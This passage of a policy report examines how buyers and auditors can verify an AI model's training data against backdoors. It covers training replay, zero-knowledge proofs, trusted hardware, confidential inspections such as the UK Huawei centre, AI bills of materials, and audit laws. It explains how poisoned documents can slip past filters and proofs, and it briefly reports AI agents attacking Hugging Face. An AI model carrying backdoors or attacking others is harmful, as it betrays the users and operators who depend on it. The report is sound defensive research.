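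The poison was also much more concentrated than it would be in pretraining. Each batch held 16,384 tokens, so 10% is about 1,640 tokens, roughly the length of one poisoned document in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A training step for Open-1B, the model that Gensyn built for exact replay, used about 4.9 million tokens. The same document would make up about 0.03% of that step, a concentration about 300 times lower than any Alice had to detect. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on larger models and on pretraining.

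The method requires Alice and Bob to use identical hardware. Alice cannot use it to check LoRA fine-tuning, because LoRA leaves the layers she examines unchanged. Checking several steps at once reduces accuracy, because her frozen layers differ more from Bob's with each step.

Alice catches Bob only if he lies about the batch. If the supplier's data contains an outsider's poisoned documents and Bob reports them honestly, Alice repeats the same poisoned step, gets nearly the same weights and accepts his work. The method could help the agency's supplier catch a dishonest engineer, but it would not detect poison the supplier had unknowingly collected from the web.

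### Repeating the run exactly

An auditor who can reproduce the weights exactly doesn't need to allow for differences. Researchers call this verifiable training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh achieved exact reproduction on three different Nvidia chips in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer calculates with more digits than the final result needs, then rounds after each intermediate operation. For example, two chips might produce 2.3612 and 2.3613, which both round to 2.36.

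Rounding can fail to make two chips' results match when a value lies close to a boundary. If one chip gets 2.3649 and the other gets 2.3651, the first rounds to 2.36 and the second to 2.37. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values and gives the auditor this record, so that the auditor can round the same way. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced the training of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and of a smaller image model.

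The scheme is called "optimistic" because people accept the developer's result unless an auditor repeats the run and contests it. If the developer publishes a hash of the weights after every step, an auditor who reaches a different final hash can find where the two runs diverged by comparing their hashes at the middle of the run, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For the 80,957 steps of Open-1B, this takes at most 17 comparisons.

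Open-1B, from September 2026, is the largest model for which anyone has shown verifiable training. It needed no rounding record because every chip calculated the same way. The random seed and the list of data files determine the order of its training data, so an auditor with one computer can reconstruct any batch the whole cluster used.

A company with secret data could use the same method with an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, but the auditor would need the data, the code and a lot of computing power. Checking every step takes about as much computation as the training did.

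### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For example, a developer could prove that it ran a certain program on the dataset with a certain root and obtained weights with a certain hash. The verifier would not need to see the data or the weights.

To create the proof, the developer expresses the training calculation as equations between whole numbers, using only the remainders after division by a large prime number *p*. It commits to the intermediate results. A common technique then turns the equations into a claim that two polynomials are equal, which the verifier tests at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a false claim passes one such test with a probability of at most:

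d / p

If *d* is 1,000 and *p* is about 10⁷⁶, this probability is negligible. The verifier therefore has little work to do, but the developer has a lot, because the equations must cover every forward pass, backward pass and weight update.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B needed would take more than two years even for the image model, and Open-1B is about 160 times larger.

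Fine-tuning with LoRA is easier to prove because the developer trains only a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a manifest listing the data sources, their licences, the processing steps, and limits on how much of each source the developer may use. The developer commits to the manifest and the data, proves each training step, and combines these proofs into a single certificate.

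Proving a step took between 17 and 31 seconds, and checking the final certificate took less than 0.2 seconds. At 31 seconds per step, a run of 1,000 steps would take just under nine hours to prove. The system replaces some of the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

The certificate covers only the fine-tuning and provides no evidence about how the public model used as the starting point was trained. If the agency's supplier had fine-tuned an open-weight model that already contained a backdoor, it could prove every step of its own work and still deliver the backdoor.

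The largest-scale result for this kind of proof is also limited to LoRA fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which took about 250 seconds to prove one training step on a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Proving provenance without proving training

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids most of this overhead by not proving the training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, owns a dataset and signs a description that includes the dataset's Merkle root. A provider receives the data and fine-tunes a model on it. A user, who doesn't see the data, asks the model a question and receives an answer with a proof that the model learned from the authorised dataset.

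The provider calculates the change in each layer's weights, ΔW, and combines it with a list of numbers *v* that it derives from the signed description:

B = ΔW₁v₁ + ΔW₂v₂ + … + ΔWₙvₙ

It then proves that the authority's signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights, and that it calculated B correctly. Namazi and colleagues say a valid proof implies that the dataset influenced the model's state.

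This conclusion seems too strong for the calculation they describe. If ΔW is (0.2, −0.1) and *v* is (3, 5), then B is 0.1. A supplier who trained on different data would get a different ΔW, but could calculate a correct B for that too. The formula links the weights to the description of the dataset, but doesn't show that training on the dataset produced them. The proof would give the agency good evidence that an authority had approved a dataset, but weak evidence that the supplier had trained only on it.

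### Proving how a finished model behaves

Liang and colleagues (October 2026) also leave out the training steps, but they claim less. The developer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer cannot adjust the model to do well on it.

An auditor could use this to confirm a claimed test score, or to check whether the model predicts a particular document suspiciously well. But this is still a test of behaviour, with the same weaknesses as testing from outside, and it provides no evidence about which data the developer used.

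Liang and colleagues estimate that each proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. They timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs and added the results, rather than producing a complete proof for a real model.

### A proposal for the largest models

Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof for the pretraining of a leading model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that producing one would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They argue that a different design could add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

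In one design, the developer's machines hash selected intermediate results during training and publish the root hashes. An auditor installs a device that records hashes of the traffic between machines, so the developer cannot invent a training run. The auditor later picks training steps at random. The developer repeats each one on its own machines and proves that a random sample of the calculations matches the published hashes. The auditor never sees the data or the weights.

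This approach takes less work because the developer proves only a sample of the training steps. Sampling is a good way to catch a developer who used a different dataset throughout, but it could easily miss poisoned data in a few steps. Volunteers who replay random steps of Open-1B could miss poisoned data for the same reason.

The proposal is also far from working. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a first version to take about three years. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only some of a model's weights for each token, although many leading models depend on both.

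### Training inside trusted hardware

The developer can also ask a hardware manufacturer to vouch for the training run. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner cannot secretly change. Zingg and colleagues explain how training in such an environment would work:

1. When the training program starts, the processor computes a hash of the program's code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
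2. The training program records the hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces.
3. It puts these in a signed report, which is the attestation.
4. A user checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the published code, data and weights.

If the developer changes the code or the data, the report no longer matches. The user doesn't have to trust the developer's account of the run, but does have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection, for instance through a side channel such as power use or timing.

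Akgül and colleagues write that trusted hardware alone cannot establish which data a developer used. Zingg and colleagues' description suggests that this depends on the program the hardware runs. If the protected program hashes all the data itself, the attestation covers the data. If the hardware only confirms which program ran, the developer could have given that program any data.

An outsider without the data can check that the hash in the report matches an earlier commitment, but cannot tell what the hash represents. Zingg and colleagues therefore regard full public verification as a benefit that only fully open models can offer.

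According to their October 2026 review, researchers have shown attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning. The main obstacle is hardware, which newer Nvidia chips may remove by extending this protection to graphics processors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies make such hardware, so countries that don't trust those companies could not rely on it to check one another's training runs.

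### Proven origin and clean content

The table compares the four approaches.

| Approach | Who outside the developer must see the data | What a successful check supports | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial retraining | The auditor | The weights are close to what the declared data would produce | 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning only (Proof-of-Training-Steps) |
| Exact replay | The auditor, or everyone if the data is public | The declared data and code produced exactly these weights, in the steps checked | 1.61 billion, full pretraining (Open-1B) |
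| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Nobody | The committed data produced these weights under the stated program | 13 billion, one LoRA step (VeriLoRA) |
| Attested training | Nobody, unless they want to know what the hash represents | The same, if the hardware is sound | Small models and fine-tuning |

None of these results is evidence that the data is clean. Suppose a future scheme works perfectly on the agency's assistant. The agency would then know two things about the weights *W* and the hidden dataset *D*:

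W = Train(D) and R(D) = h

The first equation holds if training on *D* produced the weights, and the second holds if *D* is the dataset with the published root *h*. They can both hold whatever *D* contains. If an outsider posted 250 poisoned documents and the developer collected them before computing the root, those documents are part of *D*. Honest training on *D* then puts the backdoor in the weights, and the proof is still valid.

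The proof is more useful against a developer's employees than against the developer itself. If an engineer swaps a batch after the developer has committed to the dataset, the first equation no longer holds. A dishonest developer can still plant a backdoor, but it has to include the poisoned data in the committed dataset, where an investigator may find it later.

Proof of origin also makes other evidence about the data more valuable. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government auditor who cannot connect the weights to the data may be inspecting material that the developer never used. With a valid proof, the auditor knows that whatever they find, or fail to find, in *D* applies to the data behind this model. An API customer also needs evidence that the supplier is serving those same weights, which a proof of training doesn't provide.

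### What a developer could prove about hidden data

A developer can prove a claim about secret data if a program can check the claim. The simplest such claim is that the data doesn't include a particular document. The developer sorts the document hashes before building the Merkle tree and proves once that they are in order. Suppose the sorted list is 14, 27, 58, 91 and the document in question has the hash 40. The developer shows that 27 and 58 are next to each other in the list. A hash of 40 would have to be between them, so the document isn't in the data, and the verifier has seen only two hashes.

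The agency could use this to check for its own code. It would give the supplier the hashes of its private files, and the supplier would prove that none of those files is in the committed dataset. If the supplier also proved that the model came from that dataset, the agency would have better evidence than it could get from membership inference or a canary. But the proof would rule out only exact copies, because a copy with one extra space has a different hash.

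Excluding a whole source requires labelling each document with its source. Akgül and colleagues describe a system that can prove that a fine-tuning run respected the licences and limits in its manifest. A developer could prove in the same way that no document is labelled as coming from a banned website, but the proof would not show that the labels are right. If someone had copied a page from the banned site to another site, the developer would have labelled it with the second site's name.

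Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way for developers to prove that their data passed a content filter throughout training. Such a proof can't rule out influences that the filter misses. In the owl experiments, the student model was trained on number sequences that had all passed a strict format filter, but it still picked up the teacher model's preference for owls.

A narrower claim would help the agency more. The supplier could prove that exactly 20,000 documents in the committed dataset contain the agency's name, then show the agency those documents and prove that each belongs to the dataset. The agency's staff could read all of them without seeing the rest of the data. Finding nothing suspicious would be good evidence that nobody planted a backdoor using documents that name the agency, though an attacker might have used an abbreviation or a project name instead. Nobody has yet proved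 a claim like this for the pretraining data of a large model.

The agency would most like a proof that the data contains no poison. Such a proof would require a program that recognises every poisoned document, and none exists.

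## Can confidential inspection and disclosure replace public access?

No program can certify hidden data as free of poison, but a developer can let a few people inspect it confidentially. The inspectors promise to keep the data secret and then report what they found. Buyers of closed-source software have relied on inspections like this for decades.

Many security evaluations follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer products. The developer sets out its security claims in a document called a security target. A laboratory approved by a national authority then tests the product and studies its design documents and, at higher evaluation levels, its source code. The laboratory keeps this material confidential. If the product passes, the authority issues a certificate, and customers can read the claims and a report on the evaluation without seeing the code.

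The certificate covers only the stated claims, for one version of the product. A laboratory could assess the agency's coding assistant this way, but the result would be evidence against a backdoor only if the security target made a claim about backdoors and the laboratory had a good way to test it.

### The UK's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) is a well-documented case of confidential inspection on a much larger scale. It opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between the British government and Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. Huawei owned the centre. Its staff examined Huawei's products, including the source code, and reported to the UK's network operators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

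The arrangements had to satisfy both the government and Huawei. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, government security teams assessed the site and Huawei approved it to hold all the company's source code. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

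In 2018 the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and told the operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Yet the board said it could give only limited assurance that the UK could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. It reached the same conclusion the following year.

### Why access to the source code was not enough

The centre had source code, but the networks ran binaries, the executable files that a compiler makes from source code. The inspectors could not show that Huawei had built those binaries from the code they had read. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that their first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have provided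 it since 2017.

Even with the full code, the inspectors struggled to rebuild the products. Huawei's build machines held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same source. By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight product builds to their source code. This was good evidence that the centre had inspected the software running in those networks, but the board could still give only limited assurance.

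The match showed where the binaries came from, but the code was poor. The HCSEC Oversight Board had already warned that the link between source and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". Huawei's programmers broke the company's own rules for secure code, and many products relied on an old operating system that was about to lose mainstream support. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that switched off other protections.

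Huawei also maintained many versions of each product. Four British operators used five versions of its 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each one. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports more matched builds and prompt repairs during 2020, but no overall improvement in software quality.

The NCSC believed the defects came from weak engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state, and it regarded their discovery as a sign that the inspections were working. This is a fair judgement. Even limited assurance was worth having, because the operators knew about the flaws and could protect their networks against them. Buyers who expect a clean certificate may undervalue an inspection that finds problems.

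### What an auditor of training data could examine

An audit of the supplier's training data could fail in the same ways. The supplier might show the auditor the pretraining text but leave out a set of post-training examples, even without intending to deceive. The auditor would also need evidence that the data produced the weights, which an exact replay of the training run or a cryptographic proof could provide in principle. Even a complete dataset with a proven link to the weights could contain poisoned examples.

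The auditor would have a harder job than the inspectors in Banbury in one respect. Software tools can scan a whole program for known kinds of mistake, but they cannot scan training data for poisoned text in the same way. An auditor would do better to examine how the developer handled the data and to search it for particular things.

Auditors could start by checking the list of sources against the stored files. Suppose the developer collected 900 million documents and its filtering logs record the removal of 640 million, so 260 million should remain. If the training set has 260,000,250, 250 documents came from somewhere else. An engineer could delete 250 documents and add 250 others without changing the total, so auditors should also compare the hashes of the documents before and after filtering.

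The auditor could also test the filters, as Graf and colleagues did with those of the open Dolma 3 dataset. Working on the premises, the auditor could write 1,000 documents of the kind an attacker might post, run them through a copy of the filters and count how many pass. If 55 passed, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to get about 4,500 into the unfiltered data. The result would be useful even if the real data contained no poison.

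Filters do not stop an employee from adding documents later, so the auditor would need to know who could change the data between filtering and training. The auditor could read the access records, interview the engineers and try to alter a file from an ordinary employee's account. This work would be familiar to a security auditor and does not require judging what poisoned text looks like.

Targeted searches address the agency's own concerns most directly. The agency could give the auditor a list of its projects, servers and web domains, and the auditor could read every document that mentions them. The list would be sensitive, since an attacker could learn from it which names the agency worries about. The auditor should be able to run the search without showing the list to the developer.

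An auditor can help test the agency's fifth claim, about secrets in the training data, by searching the data for strings in the format of an access key and then trying to make the model complete each one. If the data contains 400 such keys and the model completes none of them, that is much better evidence than 400 blind attempts from outside, though a different prompt might still extract a key.

### How to arrange secure access

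The developer could let auditors inspect the data in a room, on a computer with no connection to any outside network. The auditors would take away only a report that the developer had checked for trade secrets. Because the developer would not have to send anyone a copy, auditors might be able to read licensed material that the developer has no right to publish, if the licence allows it.

Illinois lawmakers considered similar arrangements for audits of large AI developers. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict how they take notes, make copies or remove material.

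Such restrictions protect the developer but make it harder for others to check the auditor's work. A reasonable compromise is to seal the auditor's notes and search results and leave them with the developer, so that a second auditor can examine them if there is a dispute. The developer should also keep the dataset. If the assistant behaves strangely two years later, investigators will want to search the data that produced that version of the model.

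The auditor has to choose what to examine, because a developer that selects the sample can steer the auditor away from a problem, even unintentionally. The HCSEC Oversight Board insisted that the NCSC alone should decide which Huawei products the centre analysed, and reported that a contractual matter had limited this freedom during 2020. Delays can also limit what an auditor examines. That year, Huawei missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested, although the board found no harm to the centre's work.

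Another difficulty is that the developer usually pays the inspector. The Illinois text bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. Other forms of dependence are harder to remove. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. It used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but few independent bodies could have paid for the same work.

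The Huawei centre is evidence that inspectors can criticise a company that owns their workplace. They had government clearance, a government body that set their priorities and an annual check on their independence. Ernst & Young, which carried out that check, did not assess the quality of the technical work. The agency would need separate evidence that its auditors were good at examining training data, which few people have any experience of doing.

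### What the auditor could certify

An auditor should certify specific findings, as a Common Criteria laboratory does, and name the model version they apply to. The table gives examples.

| What the auditor examines | What the auditor could certify | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source lists and document counts | The stored data matches the developer's list of sources | A listed source may contain poison |
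| Filters and their logs | The filters processed all the data and stopped a measured share of test documents | Real poison may differ from the test documents |
| Access controls and records | Only named employees could change the data after filtering | One of them may have changed it, or altered the records |
| Targeted searches | Reviewers read every document that contains the agency's listed names and found nothing suspicious | The trigger may use another name, or the poison may look harmless |

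These findings would improve the agency's assurance case, though they would not prove that the model has no backdoor. At present the agency can only assume that the developer filtered its data well. After an audit, it could cite the test of the filters and state its remaining assumptions, such as that the auditor was competent and saw all the data.

In some ways an auditor would learn more than the public learns from a fully open model, because developers that publish data do not normally publish records of which employees had access to it, and may leave out licensed documents. But when data is public, anyone can repeat an earlier search, try a new idea or disagree with the first reviewer. A confidential auditor's mistake may go unnoticed because nobody else can look at the data.

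The findings would also go out of date, because a developer may repeat post-training with new examples even while it keeps the same pretraining data for many months. The agency would need to know whether the version it uses is the one inspectors examined, as the British operators did with their different base stations.

### AI bills of materials

A developer that gives outsiders no access to its training data can still disclose facts about it. The most structured way is an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software used to build an AI system. In 2023, Lai and Spring at CISA asked for these lists to include training data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces how the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries took up the idea, publishing a shared vision in 2025 and guidelines later.

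In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines on the minimum that a list should contain. Ten of the fields describe datasets. The guidelines add to the existing requirements for software lists, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says apply to all software, though AI systems may need more.

| Field | What the developer enters | How it could help with security |
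|---|---|---|
| Name | A name that publicly identifies the dataset | Buyers can look for reported problems with it |
| Description | Its use, such as pretraining, fine-tuning or evaluation, and possibly whether it is public | Shows at which stage a bad dataset could have affected the model |
| Content | Subject matter and file format | Shows whether the model learned from code, for example |
| Identifier | A web address or other unique reference | Separates datasets with similar names |
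| Hash | A fingerprint of the dataset file | Reveals later changes to the file |
| Provenance | Who created the data, where it came from, and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, including how they made any synthetic data | Helps identify routes for poisoning |
| Statistical properties | Figures such as averages and ranges, where relevant | May reveal a large change between versions |
| Sensitivity | Whether it includes personal, copyrighted, medical, financial or national security data | Indicates what the model might leak |
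| Dependency relationship | The software used to make and maintain it, and any dataset it derives from | Helps trace a problem in a tool or an earlier dataset |
| Licence | A link to the terms of use | Little direct help |

In the fields for models, the developer also describes the kinds of training it used, names any earlier model it fine-tuned or used as a teacher, and gives a hash of the weights. The earlier model matters because a student model can pick up its teacher's preferences from data that looks harmless. In a separate field for security controls, the developer can mention how it curates its training data.

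Of the ten dataset fields, provenance is the most useful to the agency but also the easiest to fill in vaguely. "Web crawling" would be a true answer for almost every large model. The guidelines give examples of what to enter but don't specify how much detail is enough. No field covers the results of searches for poisoned data or tests of the filters.

A bill of materials also shows only what the developer states. A digital signature on the list does not guarantee that the entries are true or the data clean. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that a list is not enough by itself, and recommends connecting it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

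That connection already works well for ordinary software. A dataset's entry becomes useful in the same way once someone reports a problem with that dataset. If researchers found poison in a public collection next year, an agency with a good bill of materials could learn the same day whether its assistant was affected. The bill would not help with poison in text that the supplier had crawled itself, because no outsider could have examined that text.

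The list is more valuable when an auditor can check it, because the agency then has a reason to believe it. An auditor in the developer's secure room can verify the list's specific claims by recomputing the hash of each dataset and comparing the other entries with the files and logs.

### Public summaries in the EU and California

EU law already requires developers of general-purpose models to describe their training data publicly. Using an official template, they must report the data's modalities and approximate size, name the large public datasets they used, and state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. For text from the web, they must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content collected, with a lighter rule for small companies. They must also describe how they respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content.

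Under the AI Act, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights. The template serves that purpose better than it serves security. A newspaper can find out whether a developer collected a lot of text from its site. The agency could check whether any listed domains had changed hands shortly before the developer collected the data, but the few small, expired domains an attacker might buy would probably be among the 90% that the summary leaves out.

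California's AB 2013 requires a similar "high-level summary" from developers that offer generative AI to people in the state. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and the dates of collection. The developer must also state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether it bought or licensed the data, how it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

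The entries on cleaning and synthetic data could have some security value, because the agency can use them to decide what to ask next. But a developer can fill in both in general terms, and neither law requires it to report how well its filters block poisoned data. The summaries mainly serve copyright holders and consumers. An agency could use a summary as a starting point for its assurance case, but should not count it as evidence that the data is safe.

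### Who can compel access or an audit?

Regulators can demand more than the public sees. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can request their technical documentation, which must explain where the training data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it. It can also evaluate a model, possibly with access to the source code. Officials have to protect trade secrets, so the agency would not normally see what they learned. The Commission uses these powers to check compliance with the Act and investigate Europe-wide risks, but it does not certify coding assistants for buyers.

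Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

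The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, in particular with its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight could qualify. A planted weakness in one agency's code probably would not, unless it led to harm on that scale.

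The engrossed text lists ten topics for the plan, including the protection of unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but none of them mentions training data. An auditor might still have grounds to examine the data. If the agency's supplier wrote in its plan that it screens training data for poisoning, the auditor would have to check that claim and might reasonably need the filtering logs. If the supplier left the subject out, the auditor would have much less reason to ask about it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that the later, enrolled version also sets rules on access for audits.

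California has concentrated on the auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first verification organisations. The California State Assembly's *SB 813*, a committee analysis written before the final vote, describes two kinds of audit, one that checks compliance with state law and one that measures a model against an advanced safety standard.

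MLex (2026) calls the California legislation a first step towards future audit requirements, which seems right. A register could help the agency find a qualified auditor. But the auditor would still need the supplier's permission to examine the training data, and a safety standard would help only if it covered that data.

In 2026, AI laboratories also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their organisations. The pledge covers training data only if the evaluators' terms of access include it. An evaluator can test a model for dangerous abilities, or watch how the company decides to release it, without opening the dataset. Before relying on an evaluator, the agency should ask whether the evaluator can search the whole dataset, read the filtering and access records, and publish findings the developer dislikes.
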